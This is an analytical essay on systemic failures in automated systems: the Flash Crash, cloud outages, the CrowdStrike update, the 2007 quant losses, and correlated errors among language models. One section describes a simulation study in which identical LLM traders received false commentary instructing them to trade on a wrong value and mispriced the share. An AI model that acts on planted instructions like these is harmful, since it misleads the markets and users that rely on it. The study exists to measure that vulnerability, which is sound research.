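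A rule written beforehand stopped the market for five seconds, which cut the feedback loop. That was too short for the people in charge to investigate the crash or catch up with the machines, and afterwards the programs could trade as fast as before. This is the strongest evidence in the episode for the structural explanation, although we can't tell from a single event whether the price was about to turn anyway. A defender of the speed explanation can reply that the halt worked because it gave slower buyers time to arrive, and that stopping a market for five seconds is a way of slowing it down.

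### The spread to shares

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, carried the fall from futures to shares. They bought the cheap E-mini futures and sold either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index.

In the share market, many firms' trading systems then paused automatically because prices had moved past preset limits. The pauses were meant to give staff time to assess the situation. Staff had to consider whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms then reduced the amount they offered to trade or withdrew altogether. Some went back to trading by hand, but could handle only some of the shares they usually traded because volume had risen almost tenfold.

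As buyers disappeared, some orders to sell met only "stub quotes". Firms post these placeholder prices far from the market price to satisfy a rule, and do not expect anyone to accept them. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled them. These trades made the crash famous, but more than 98% of the shares traded between 2.40 and 3.00 pm sold within 10% of their 2.40 pm price.

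Pausing seems to have helped in the futures market and done harm in the share market. The futures halt stopped everyone at once, and both buyers and sellers could place new orders before trading resumed. In the share market, each firm paused on its own while sell orders kept arriving, including many stop-loss orders from small investors. These pauses removed buyers who would have corrected the fall, but left the self-reinforcing part of the loop running.

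The speed explanation fits the share market better than the futures market. For about a quarter of an hour, shares traded faster than staff could check their data and systems. Most share prices returned to normal by about 3.00 pm, after staff had had time to make those checks. Borch (2016) reports in *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash* that CNBC published an article at 2.58 pm describing a selloff that was "feeding on itself". By then, E-mini futures had been recovering for more than ten minutes.

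### What caused the crash

The regulators' staff thought that the automated sale had triggered the crash, and that interactions between programs had then drained the market of buyers. The sale was little more than 1% of that day's trading in the E-mini, which makes it seem too small to have triggered a crash. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, which also covers the crashes of 1929 and 1987, argues that seemingly small imbalances between buyers and sellers are extreme if one measures time by the pace of business in the particular market.

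The regulators' figures also support the view that the sale was the trigger. Between 2.32 and 2.45 pm, investors selling to reduce their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts, while investors buying to hold bought about 50,000. Without the fund's 35,000, purchases would have slightly exceeded sales. This calculation is rough, because other investors were partly reacting to price falls that the fund had helped to cause.

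The same fund group had made a sale of at least this size within the previous year, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. In May 2010 it sold that many in 20 minutes, at least 15 times as fast. Defenders of the speed explanation can cite this difference, but the group also controlled the earlier sale better, using some manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. A program that sells less when the price falls is a corrective loop. Because the two sales differed in both speed and control, comparing them cannot tell us which difference mattered.

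Kirilenko and colleagues examined the trades of more than 15,000 E-mini accounts on 6 May and the three days before. They identified accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. The second-by-second relationship between price changes and these traders' holdings did not change significantly while prices collapsed. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The fund was selling many times more than both groups combined had been willing to hold, so the price had to fall far enough to attract other buyers.

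If the fast traders behaved on 6 May as they had on the three days before, their speed alone was not enough to cause a crash. The market also lacked slack. But Kirilenko and colleagues had records only of completed trades, so their finding does not cover orders that fast traders withdrew, and the disappearance of waiting orders was central to the crash.

Their evidence does not clear the fast traders either. These traders sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell steeply shortly before the halt, while the slower market makers held on to theirs until after it. On the three ordinary days, the fast traders made about a third of the purchases that accepted an existing offer, but bought almost 58% of the last 100 contracts before each price rise. They were taking the last offers at the old price, which left slower traders with a worse one. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues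 concluded that the fast traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it "by demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants". In that account speed amplifies a crash, as the critics argue.

The regulators emphasised the arbitrageurs' part in passing the fall on to shares. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, offered what they called suggestive evidence that arbitrage had broken down, so that the fund could sell only to buyers in the futures market. In an article on INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's website, they reported that the E-mini was at one point more than 1% cheaper than SPY, a gap that arbitrageurs would normally close. They estimated that the sale cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million more than it should have, roughly 2% to 6% of the sale's value.

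The link between the two markets carried the fall into shares, but it also brought in buyers for the futures, and the fall probably became steeper when the link failed. So coupling does not seem to have been simply dangerous. The accounts are compatible if arbitrageurs passed on part of the selling until the price gap between the markets became too wide or too risky for them. The regulators' staff suggested that prices may have been moving so fast that buyers and arbitrageurs were unable or unwilling to step in. If so, speed helped to break the link, though nobody has shown this directly.

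Prosecutors later added a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, to the suspects. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing orders meant to mislead other traders, but Borch notes that it is still disputed whether his trading could have produced the crash. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, had already written in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Borch also argues that the real economic damage was limited, and that people keep returning to the crash because it fits old fears about technology and herd behaviour. That is a reason not to base a general theory on this crash alone, however well documented it is.

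### Failures that outlast their trigger

In the Flash Crash, the fund whose selling triggered the failure was still selling while prices recovered. Large computer services, by contrast, often stay broken after engineers have removed the trigger. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) and argued that its root cause is the loop that keeps the failure going, rather than the trigger.

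Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and its customers' programs send 700. A program that gets no answer within a second gives up and tries again, at most twice. A network fault then cuts the service off for 20 seconds. Every request fails and every program makes all three attempts, so 2,100 requests a second are arriving when the network comes back. The service works through them in order, but the queue is so long that by the time it answers a request, the program that sent it has given up and sent another. The failure therefore continues after the network recovers, with the service running at full capacity but answering almost no requests in time.

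If customers had been sending only 300 requests a second, three attempts each would have made 900, and the service would have recovered by itself. The threshold is a third of 1,000, or about 333. Bronson and colleagues call a system above such a threshold vulnerable. It may work normally for years, but a large enough shock will push it into a state that it cannot leave without help. Operators often run systems this way on purpose, because staying below 333 requests a second would leave two thirds of the machines idle. Like the hospitals in the previous section, they are giving up slack for efficiency.

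The failure in this example depends on the system's structure and on how fast work arrives compared with how fast the service can do it. A service three times as fast could handle 2,100 requests a second and would recover, so, contrary to the speed explanation, faster machines make this system safer, although programs that retry sooner make it less safe. Human response time affects only how long the failure lasts. Engineers can end it by turning away most customers for a few minutes, if they realise that they need to.

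### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services, which rents computing services to other companies, had a long outage of this kind in its Northern Virginia data centres on 19 and 20 October 2025. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) describes the events.

The outage started with the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services depend on. One program regularly drew up plans for which machines the address should lead to, and several copies of another program put the plans into effect. One copy became unusually slow. It had checked before starting that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it finished, a faster copy had installed a much newer plan, which the slow copy overwrote. The faster copy then ran its routine clean-up and deleted the slow copy's plan because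 it was many versions out of date. The address no longer led to any machine, and the automation could not repair it.

The trigger was therefore the slower of two copies of the same program. Each copy was doing what its programmers intended, so this part of the outage resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents.

DynamoDB began to fail at 11.48 pm Pacific time. Engineers had traced the problem to the address by 12.38 am and restored the address by 2.25 am. Customers could connect again by about 2.40 am, just under three hours after the start. But the outage was not a simple chain of failures, so more than cleanup remained.

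The DynamoDB failure also affected Amazon's virtual machine service. A management program there holds a lease on each physical server, a claim that it has to keep renewing, and renewal depended on DynamoDB. During the failure, leases gradually expired. A server without a lease kept running its existing virtual machines but could not take new ones. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew all the expired leases at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failed attempt added work to the queue. Amazon called this congestive collapse.

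The company had no established procedure for recovering from this. Its engineers tried several remedies, and at 4.14 am they began to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines that ran the program, which emptied the queues. By 5.28 am the program had leases on all the servers. The loop had kept the failure going for almost two hours after the engineers repaired the original fault, and it stopped only after they limited the work and restarted the machines.

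Problems then spread to the load balancers, which distribute traffic across many machines. New virtual machines were joining before their network settings had reached them, so healthy machines failed automatic checks. The system removed them, then put them back when they passed a later check. This constant switching overloaded the checking system, which delayed the checks and caused more removals, so a corrective mechanism had become self-reinforcing. Engineers turned off the automatic removals at 9.36 am and turned them back on at 2.09 pm, more than 14 hours after the first fault.

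Amazon does not use Bronson and colleagues' term, but the lease failure fits it closely. Outsiders cannot check the details of the company's account, though it is unflattering and describes a specific sequence of events. It gives little support to the idea that the machines were simply too fast for people, since the engineers had hours to respond. They needed that time because nobody had planned for all the leases expiring together, and because reducing the work was not the obvious remedy for a system that was failing to get through it.

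### Loops among AI agents

AI agents can form loops too, when one agent acts on what another has produced. Researchers at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, have tried to list the kinds to expect. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, started from an existing classification of emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a whole system that nobody could deduce from its parts. The classification depends largely on how the whole acts back on the parts. It also has a category for the emergence of entirely new systems, such as life and culture, which they set aside. The rest comes down to these cases:

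| Feedback from the whole to its parts | What they expect | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The system does what its parts make it do, or has a plain fault | A mechanical watch |
| Reinforcing and corrective | A stable balance | Language models trained on web pages that people have corrected |
| Only one of the two | Instability | Language models trained on unchecked web pages, some of them written by language models |
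| Many loops, some faster than others | Depends on which loops dominate | Echo chambers on social media |

In the unstable training case, models publish false statements, later models learn from them, and both the web and the models get worse. For echo chambers, Darius and colleagues cite a simulated social network populated only by AI agents, where opposing echo chambers formed even though no algorithm recommended posts. The experiment suggests that such loops do not need human users, though the agents may have been copying human habits, since language models learn from human writing.

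*When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, Help Net Security's press summary of the study, mentions further risks, including strong coupling between agents and small changes in one agent's behaviour that spread until they alter the outcome for the whole system. The study groups risks by the structure of the interaction, an approach close to the structural explanation.

Darius and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and based on scenarios. They offer a taxonomy of these loops but do not measure how strong any of them is. That is a serious gap, because a loop's direction alone does not determine whether it runs away. Suppose that each new model makes one unit of fresh errors and also inherits 60% of the errors of the model before it. The total levels off at 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 units, which is worse than a single model's errors but not a collapse. If each model instead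 amplified the errors it inherited by a tenth, the total would grow with every generation. The taxonomy puts both cases under the same heading. Similarly, the claim that purely corrective feedback is unstable is true only when the corrections are too large, as in the hotel shower.

The word "negative" is also ambiguous here. Darius and colleagues use it for both harmful effects and inhibiting feedback, so in their terms positive feedback often has negative effects.

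In the taxonomy, time matters in the many-loop case, where reinforcement may act quickly and correction slowly. A false story can go round a group many times before a correction reaches it. Getting the correction there sooner would help. Slowing the whole network down would help little, because the story would still go round as many times before the correction arrived.

The training loop is very slow by comparison, running only once per generation of models. Police software that sends patrols back to where earlier patrols recorded crime also creates a loop that runs over weeks or months. Loops this slow give people plenty of time to respond, if somebody measures the errors from one round to the next.

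## Many systems reacting in the same way

The first premise of the structural explanation is that a failure can grow through feedback or through homogeneous reactions, in which many separate systems respond to the same input in the same way at the same time.

Many systems can react in the same way with or without affecting one another. If a bakery uses bad flour, a thousand customers may fall ill on the same night. They share a cause, but no customer makes another one worse. If the local radio warns of a water shortage, a thousand households may fill their baths. This drains the reservoir and the pressure drops, so households that had ignored the warning start running their taps too. The households' reaction can feed on itself because it changes the conditions they all face.

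### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the problem began in February, when the company added a new way of detecting attacks to its software. The definition file for this feature listed 21 inputs, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20.

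Nobody noticed for five months, partly because the tests and the first few updates used a wildcard for the last input. A wildcard accepts any value, so the software never had to read that input. One of the updates on 19 July required a particular value. The program that checks updates before release also assumed 21 inputs, so it passed the file. On customers' computers, the software tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

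CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. Withdrawing the file did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and Microsoft posted instructions for repairing them by hand. Ten days after the update, CrowdStrike reported that the number of Windows computers online with its software was about 99% of what it had been before.

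A crash on one computer did not make a crash on any other more likely, so there was no feedback loop and no threshold to cross. The failure was large because millions of computers had the same fault and received the same file.

The speed explanation is partly convincing in this case because, as at Knight Capital, the damage grew with every second that people took to stop it. The file reached an average of about 1,800 of the affected computers every second. CrowdStrike sends out such updates quickly to keep up with new attacks.

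Since the outage, the company has released these updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines and checking the results before moving to a larger one. If it had first sent the faulty file to one in a hundred of the same machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, enough to reveal the problem. The delay between stages helps because the first failures give warning before the file reaches the other machines. Defenders of the speed explanation can claim staging as their remedy because it slows delivery, but running every customer's computer at half the speed would have achieved almost nothing, since all the machines would still have reacted together.

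### The quantitative funds of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in history reported record losses. They were quantitative funds, which buy shares that score well on their formulas and bet against those that score poorly, so a rise or fall in the whole market should make little difference to them. One Goldman Sachs fund reportedly lost more than 30% of its value in a week.

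Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed the unwind hypothesis, which is that one or more large funds had to close their positions quickly, probably to raise cash or reduce their borrowing. Their trades moved prices against the many other funds that held similar portfolios because they used similar formulas. Those funds lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further. Heavy borrowing made this much worse. Khandani and Lo calculated that a fund with $8 of positions for every $1 of its own capital, following one common strategy, would have lost about 31% over 8 and 9 August. Ratios between 4 and 10 were quite common.

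They had no access to the funds' records, so they used about 805 million trades in the shares of 1,500 American companies to work out what simple versions of the funds' strategies would have earned. They inferred from the losses that a brief wave of selling began at 10.45 am on 1 August and ended by 11.30, and that a longer one lasted from the market's opening on 6 August until about 1 pm. On 8 and 9 August the losses spread to every group of shares they looked at. Prices reversed direction on 10 August, and by the close on 13 August all five of their simulated portfolios were within 2% of their values on the morning of the 8th.

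This failure therefore took days, and managers had time to think overnight while markets were closed. Doing nothing would have worked for many of them, since funds that stayed fully invested had recovered most or all of their losses by 13 August. But each manager saw only their own fund losing money on positions that had been sound a week earlier, and cutting them was the prudent thing to do. The stop-loss orders that Min and Borch describe also protect one firm while harming the market.

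The managers probably did not understand what was happening to them, either. Khandani and Lo wrote in 2007 that industry professionals directly involved knew what had happened. A year later they thought that even these people might not have been fully aware of the wider situation. This fits Perrow's idea of interactions that people cannot see, even though the managers had plenty of time to look.

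The speed of the funds' selling mattered relative to how much the market could absorb, but hardly at all relative to how fast people can react. Khandani and Lo think the funds began closing positions in July, and that serious trouble came only when the pace picked up in August and some of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew. A slower sale might have caused little trouble. The market was already absorbing much less by late July. On 26 July a $5,000 trade moved a share's price as much as a trade of about $353,000 had on 2 July.

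Khandani and Lo describe their own inferences as "indirect, tentative, and speculative", and cannot say what set off the first sales. The failure was also not purely automated. Formulas selected the shares, but it is unclear how often a person decided to sell and how often a preset loss limit triggered the sale.

### How much safety numbers bring

Whether mistakes cancel out across a large group of systems depends on how closely the mistakes are related. People often expect them to cancel, and so expect the group to be safer than a single system.

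Suppose that N automated traders each misjudge a share's value by some amount. The errors average zero, and their variance (the average of their squares) is σ². The correlation ρ between two traders' errors is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the group's average error is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Squaring the sum of all N errors gives N squares, which each average σ², and N(N − 1) products of two different traders' errors, which each average ρσ². Dividing the total by N² and rearranging gives the formula.

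The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second does not depend on N. With a variance of 1, a hundred traders and a correlation of 0.5, the first term is 0.005 and the second is 0.5, for a total of 0.505. If the errors were uncorrelated, the total would be 0.01.

| Number of traders | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
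| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1009 | 0.5005 |

A hundred traders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are about as reliable as two whose errors are unrelated, and adding another million would barely help. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be easy to overlook, makes a hundred traders only about as reliable as nine with unrelated errors.

Like the formula for loop gain, this one has no time term, so faster trading does not change the result. It also treats the correlation as fixed, which is optimistic. Strategies that normally behave differently moved closely together in August 2007, so a correlation measured in a quiet month may be too low for a bad week.

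The formula covers errors that add up. In a market, the average error also moves a price that every trader then reacts to, and similar reactions raise the loop gain. Suppose a 1% fall in a share's price makes each fund that owns it sell enough to lower the price by another 0.02%. With 40 such funds the gain is 0.8 and the fall dies out, but with 60 it is 1.2 and the fall keeps growing.

### Language models as traders

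Lo has since co-authored a study of the same subject with AI models in place of hedge funds. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examines whether more capable language models trade more alike, and how this affects a market.

Each trader's order can be divided into two parts. The first responds to the gap between the share's price and its true value, so it pushes the price toward that value. If the price is $100 and the value is $120, this part is the buying prompted by the $20 gap. The second part is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion. If these second parts are unrelated, they cancel out across many traders. If they are correlated, some of their effect on the price remains however many traders there are.

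In the first experiment, seven models responded to 64 invented market situations, which varied in the price gap, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model to each situation, removed the part that the gap explained, and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models. They found that the remainders were more strongly correlated in pairs of more capable models, whether they measured capability by an exam-style test or by people's votes between rival answers (p ≤ 0.001 for both).

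A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021. Averaging more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, so about half the risk would remain in a group of any size. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.48, close to the 0.5 in the worked example.

The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent evidence, and one odd model could affect six of them. The remainder also overstates shared error, because it includes sensible reactions. Two good models that both read an analyst's report correctly will look correlated, while a weak model that misreads it at random will not. The floor depends on the variance as well as the correlation. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that better reasoning may reduce the variance, but they give one floor for the whole group, so their figures do not show that stronger models have a higher one.

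The second experiment simulated a market in a single share for 100 rounds. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some of the traders were copies of one language model, and the others bought and sold at random. The price followed the true value more closely as the proportion of models rose. When all the traders were models, the average gap between price and true value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, followed the value least closely because it traded most cautiously. This is evidence that agreement among traders can steady a market, although random traders are a weak comparison.

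Ross and colleagues then showed every model eight pieces of market commentary in each round. In one version the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, and the models still followed the true value. In the other, all eight contained the false claim that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower one. The commentary had no effect when the market contained only random traders. The errors grew with the models' share of the market, and were five to seven times as large in a market made up entirely of models as with random traders alone. Every order the models placed under the generic commentary pushed the price towards the true value, but under the false commentary only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

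The result is less surprising than it sounds, because each model received the same false message every round, with an instruction to act on it and no message contradicting it. Human traders who believed the message would also have mispriced the share. Ross and colleagues ran each version only three times. They used one model in each market, so they did not test whether a mixture of models would have resisted better. They point out that real markets have many related assets and traders who adapt, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

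A round in the simulation has no particular length, so the errors would have been just as large if each round had taken a week. Since no person could step in, the simulation provides evidence about how a failure grows but not about whether anyone could have stopped it.

### Do models from the same company make the same mistakes?

Ross and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same company were not significantly more alike than pairs from different companies. They conclude that buying from several companies would not address the main cause of correlated failures.

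That goes further than their data allow. The appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of these include only three pairs from the same company. Three pairs are too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared all 2,485 pairs of 71 models. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points, a small effect but clearly not chance. Agreement on wrong answers also rose with the models' accuracy, as Ross and colleagues found for trading.

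For comparison, two models that picked at random from the three wrong options of a four-option question would pick the same one a third of the time. So a customer who buys models from two companies gets only a little more variety than one who buys two models from the same company, and in both cases the models share many of their mistakes.

Shared mistakes also undermine the common practice of asking several models and taking the majority answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered questions about Colombian law. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one model chose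 the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of questions the majority was wrong even though at least one model was right.

Some evidence is weaker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 very hard science questions. The models shared only 12 confident wrong answers, and the overlap was not statistically significant.

Errors can also pass from one model to another when models consult each other. According to the mathematical analysis in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model is more likely to adopt another's wrong answer if it already leaned towards that answer. So if two advisers are wrong equally often, the one whose mistakes resemble the model's own does more damage. A group of agents that check one another's work would therefore be worst at catching the errors they share, and each check that missed such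 an error would make everyone more confident in it.

### Copying others and being alike

Economists have long worried about herding, in which investors put aside their own information and follow the crowd. Herding differs from having similar habits of thought. Two models that share a blind spot can make the same mistake even if neither has any information about the other.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), published by the Federal Reserve, repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models made more rational decisions than people had, and relied mainly on their own private information instead of market trends. Hansen and Lee think that AI trading advice could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles. But when explicitly guided to maximise profit, the models could be induced to herd. Herding can be rational, since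 the choices of many earlier traders may contain more information than a single trader has. Trading firms would probably also instruct their agents to maximise profit.

Experts disagree on the direction of the effect. In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu noted that programs might have fewer human biases or might reproduce them, and that it is also uncertain whether herding leads to instability.

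A much gloomier paper that Lee co-wrote, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), treats a large group of AI agents built on the same underlying model as a single shared risk. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under their assumptions, the expected loss in the worst cases has a minimum that does not fall as the group grows, much like the second term of the variance formula. They also consider agents that defer to one another more when conditions are bad. These agents' behaviour becomes correlated even without a common shock, which is another reason to distrust measurements from quiet periods.

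The two papers are compatible, because agents that never copy anyone can still make the same mistakes if they all run on the same model. But the later paper is preliminary and theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative, so it does not establish how large the shared risk is in today's markets.

### When identical agents disagree

An experiment published by the European Central Bank casts some doubt on the assumption, made so far, that similar systems react similarly. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated investors in a mutual fund deciding whether to take their money out. If the economy is weak enough, the fund fails whatever they do, and if it is strong enough, the fund survives even if everyone leaves. In between, it makes sense for each investor to do what the others do.

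Some of the investors were Q-learning algorithms, which estimate the value of each action by trial and error. They all learned to withdraw their money, even when the economy was strong, and together they caused a run on a healthy fund. Leaving the fund always paid a small amount, but staying sometimes paid nothing, and each time that happened the algorithm lowered its estimate of the value of staying. Anand and colleagues compare this to Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

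The other investors were language models. None of them left when the economy was strong. In the middle range they split, although they were identical and had the same instructions. Anand and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found different beliefs about what the others would do. The theory allows two outcomes in that range, and the instructions favoured neither.

Anand and colleagues then gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy. Although the information differed, the models' beliefs became more similar and they took the same action, because each now had a reason to choose one outcome over the other. The Q-learning algorithms ignored the new information.

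In *Machine Spirits* (2026), language models that traded in simulated asset markets also produced a wide range of outcomes, and it was hard to predict whether a price bubble would form. So using the same kind of model throughout a market does not guarantee the same reaction, and regulators could find the variety hard to plan for. Unpredictable reactions are not necessarily dangerous, though, since a fund is usually in less trouble if half of its investors leave than if all of them do. Both experiments are simplified, and each type of agent's behavior may depend on details of the game that a real market would not share.

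### What agreement needs in order to do harm

Uniform reactions are harmful only when they strain something the systems share, so critics who treat uniformity as a danger in itself claim too much. On a sunny afternoon, every working thermostat in a street may switch off its boiler at the same moment without harming anyone. On a very cold morning, the same thermostats all switch the boilers on, which is right for each house but may lower the pressure in the gas main they share.

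Better judgement in each system does not always remove the strain. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, the shared reaction was a mistake, and a model that recognised the false commentary would have avoided it. In August 2007, the reaction was reasonable for each fund but caused heavy losses because many funds reacted the same way. A more accurate formula for choosing shares would not have helped, and if every fund had adopted it, their portfolios would have been more alike.

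The critics' first premise needs a similar change. When many systems react the same way, a failure can be large from the start, as it was with CrowdStrike's update, but it grows by itself only if their reaction worsens the conditions that prompted it. Otherwise, reacting the same way may be harmless or even helpful, as it was when the simulated traders had accurate information.

Uniformity then looks rather like speed as the critics describe it, since it amplifies whatever the systems were going to do anyway. But adding similar funds to a market can raise its loop gain from 0.8 to 1.2, so that a disturbance that would have died out no longer does. Making every part of the same market run faster leaves the gain at 0.8.

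## What speed adds

The critics argue that speed alone does not make a system run away, because speeding up every part by the same factor changes only how long events take. In a small market with two trading programs, for example, one might check the price every second and sell 100 shares if it has fallen, while the other takes three seconds to notice a fall and then buys 250. If both programs work ten times as fast, the same sales and purchases happen in the same order and at the same prices, in a tenth of the time.

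If x(t) describes how a system behaves over time, a copy in which everything runs k times faster behaves as x(kt). Any comparison of one part of the system with another, such as the loop gain, is the same in both.

The argument holds only if everything speeds up, including the news traders respond to and the people who supervise them. But companies publish their results a few times a year, however fast their shares trade.

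Even where the argument holds, speed changes the number of crashes in a year. Suppose a market opens 250 days a year for six and a half hours a day and has one crash a year, lasting a full day. If it ran 250 times faster, it would have a crash every trading day, lasting about 90 seconds. The market would still spend 0.4% of its time crashing, so someone who sells shares once a decade would be no more likely than before to sell in a crash. But an investor with a permanent stop-loss order would be much worse off, because the order would be exposed to 250 crashes a year instead of one.

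### Three possible effects on markets

In their review for Foresight, Sornette and von der Becke asked what happens to prices as the shortest possible time between trades shrinks towards zero. One possibility is that price movements over longer periods don't change. Cutting the shortest time from a second to a millisecond might then alter how prices behave within each second, but not how they move from minute to minute or day to day.

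Another possibility is the faster film, in which crashes become more frequent in proportion to the speed of trading.

They thought a different regime, which they called "non-renormalizable", was more likely. In this regime prices never settle into a stable pattern as trading gets faster, so events at the shortest time scale affect all the longer ones. They compared it to turbulence in a fluid, and expected fast trading to accelerate bubbles and crashes and perhaps to produce new kinds of market behaviour.

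Their main evidence was that share prices are multifractal, which roughly means that calm and violent periods cluster differently at different time scales, as they do in turbulence. This describes the shape of price movements but doesn't show how they changed when trading became faster, so the case for this regime is largely an analogy.

Sornette and von der Becke thought that if the market was in this regime, fast trading would almost certainly bring more frequent crashes. The only figures they had to test this came from Nanex, a market data company that had found thousands of "mini-crashes" in single shares over a few years. Nanex counted any fall of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds in which the price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up. These mini-crashes had not become more frequent over time, which Sornette and von der Becke admitted made them hard to link to fast trading.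 They doubted that such small falls were the right events to count, but they offered no better data.

They also asked why more crashes would matter if markets recover just as fast. They answered that a crash can spread to other markets when confidence is already weak, and that the resulting losses in the real economy could take much longer to repair.

### A fixed response time

Supervisors do not react faster when their machines run faster. If they take ten minutes to stop a failure and each round lasts a minute, the failure goes through ten rounds after the first shock. If each round lasts 30 seconds, it goes through 20. The table gives the total damage from a shock of 1, including the shock itself.

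| Loop gain | Damage after 10 rounds | Damage after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.95 | 8.6 | 13.2 |
| 1.2 | 32 | 225 |

When the gain is 0.8, doubling the speed increases the damage by less than a tenth, because the failure has nearly died out after ten rounds. When the gain is 1.2, doubling the speed makes the damage seven times as large. At 0.95 the failure would eventually die out, but doubling the speed still increases the damage by about half.

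The number of rounds before staff respond is their response time divided by the length of a round. Doubling the machines' speed therefore adds as many rounds as doubling the staff's response time, so the arithmetic gives no reason to blame fast machines rather than slow staff.

Speed can also leave no time to act before the harm is irreversible. If the firm in the last row has capital of 100, it survives with one-minute rounds, because the staff stop the failure after the firm has lost 32. With 30-second rounds, the loss passes 100 in the sixteenth round, so the firm is bankrupt after eight minutes, two minutes before the staff can stop the failure.

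### Measuring the gain of a market

How much speed matters therefore depends on how close the gain is to 1. Researchers have tried to measure the gain in markets with a Hawkes process, a statistical model also used for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In the model, outside causes such as news produce some price changes at a background rate. Every change then makes further changes more likely for a while. A curve called the kernel describes the strength of this influence and how it fades. The area under the curve is the branching ratio, n. If the background rate is constant and n is below 1, n is also the proportion of all price changes that are responses to earlier ones.

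In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted this model to about 24 million price changes in E-mini futures between 1998 and 2010. The ratio was about 0.3 until the middle of 2000, rose to 0.6 by late 2002 and to 0.7 by the end of 2006, and then stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. They linked the rise to the growth of algorithmic trading. If they are right, automation raised the market's gain, which running the same process faster would not do.

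The number of trades per day had grown about twentyfold, so the researchers tested whether the model's result only reflected a busier market. They scrambled the times of the price changes within each day, keeping their number the same, and concluded that activity alone could not explain the result.

The timing fits their explanation less well. The ratio doubled between 2000 and 2002, when by their account high-frequency trading made up less than 10% of share orders. It rose by at most about 0.1 between 2005 and 2009, when high-frequency trading grew by 164%.

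Filimonov and Sornette also compared two sharp falls in spring 2010. On 27 April, after Standard & Poor's cut Greece's credit rating, the ratio stayed at its normal level. During the Flash Crash on 6 May, it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95, passing the top of its usual range about a quarter of an hour before the peak. They suggested that the ratio might help forecast such crashes. But they defined the top of the range as the level that 95% of readings stay below, so with a new reading every five minutes, an ordinary day would have about four readings above it.

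Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) studied the same futures in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* and reached a quite different result. They found that the ratio stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011, while the shortest delay between a price change and the response to it fell exponentially, roughly in step with the growth of computing power. This is very close to what the rescaling argument predicts, since the gain stayed the same while responses became faster.

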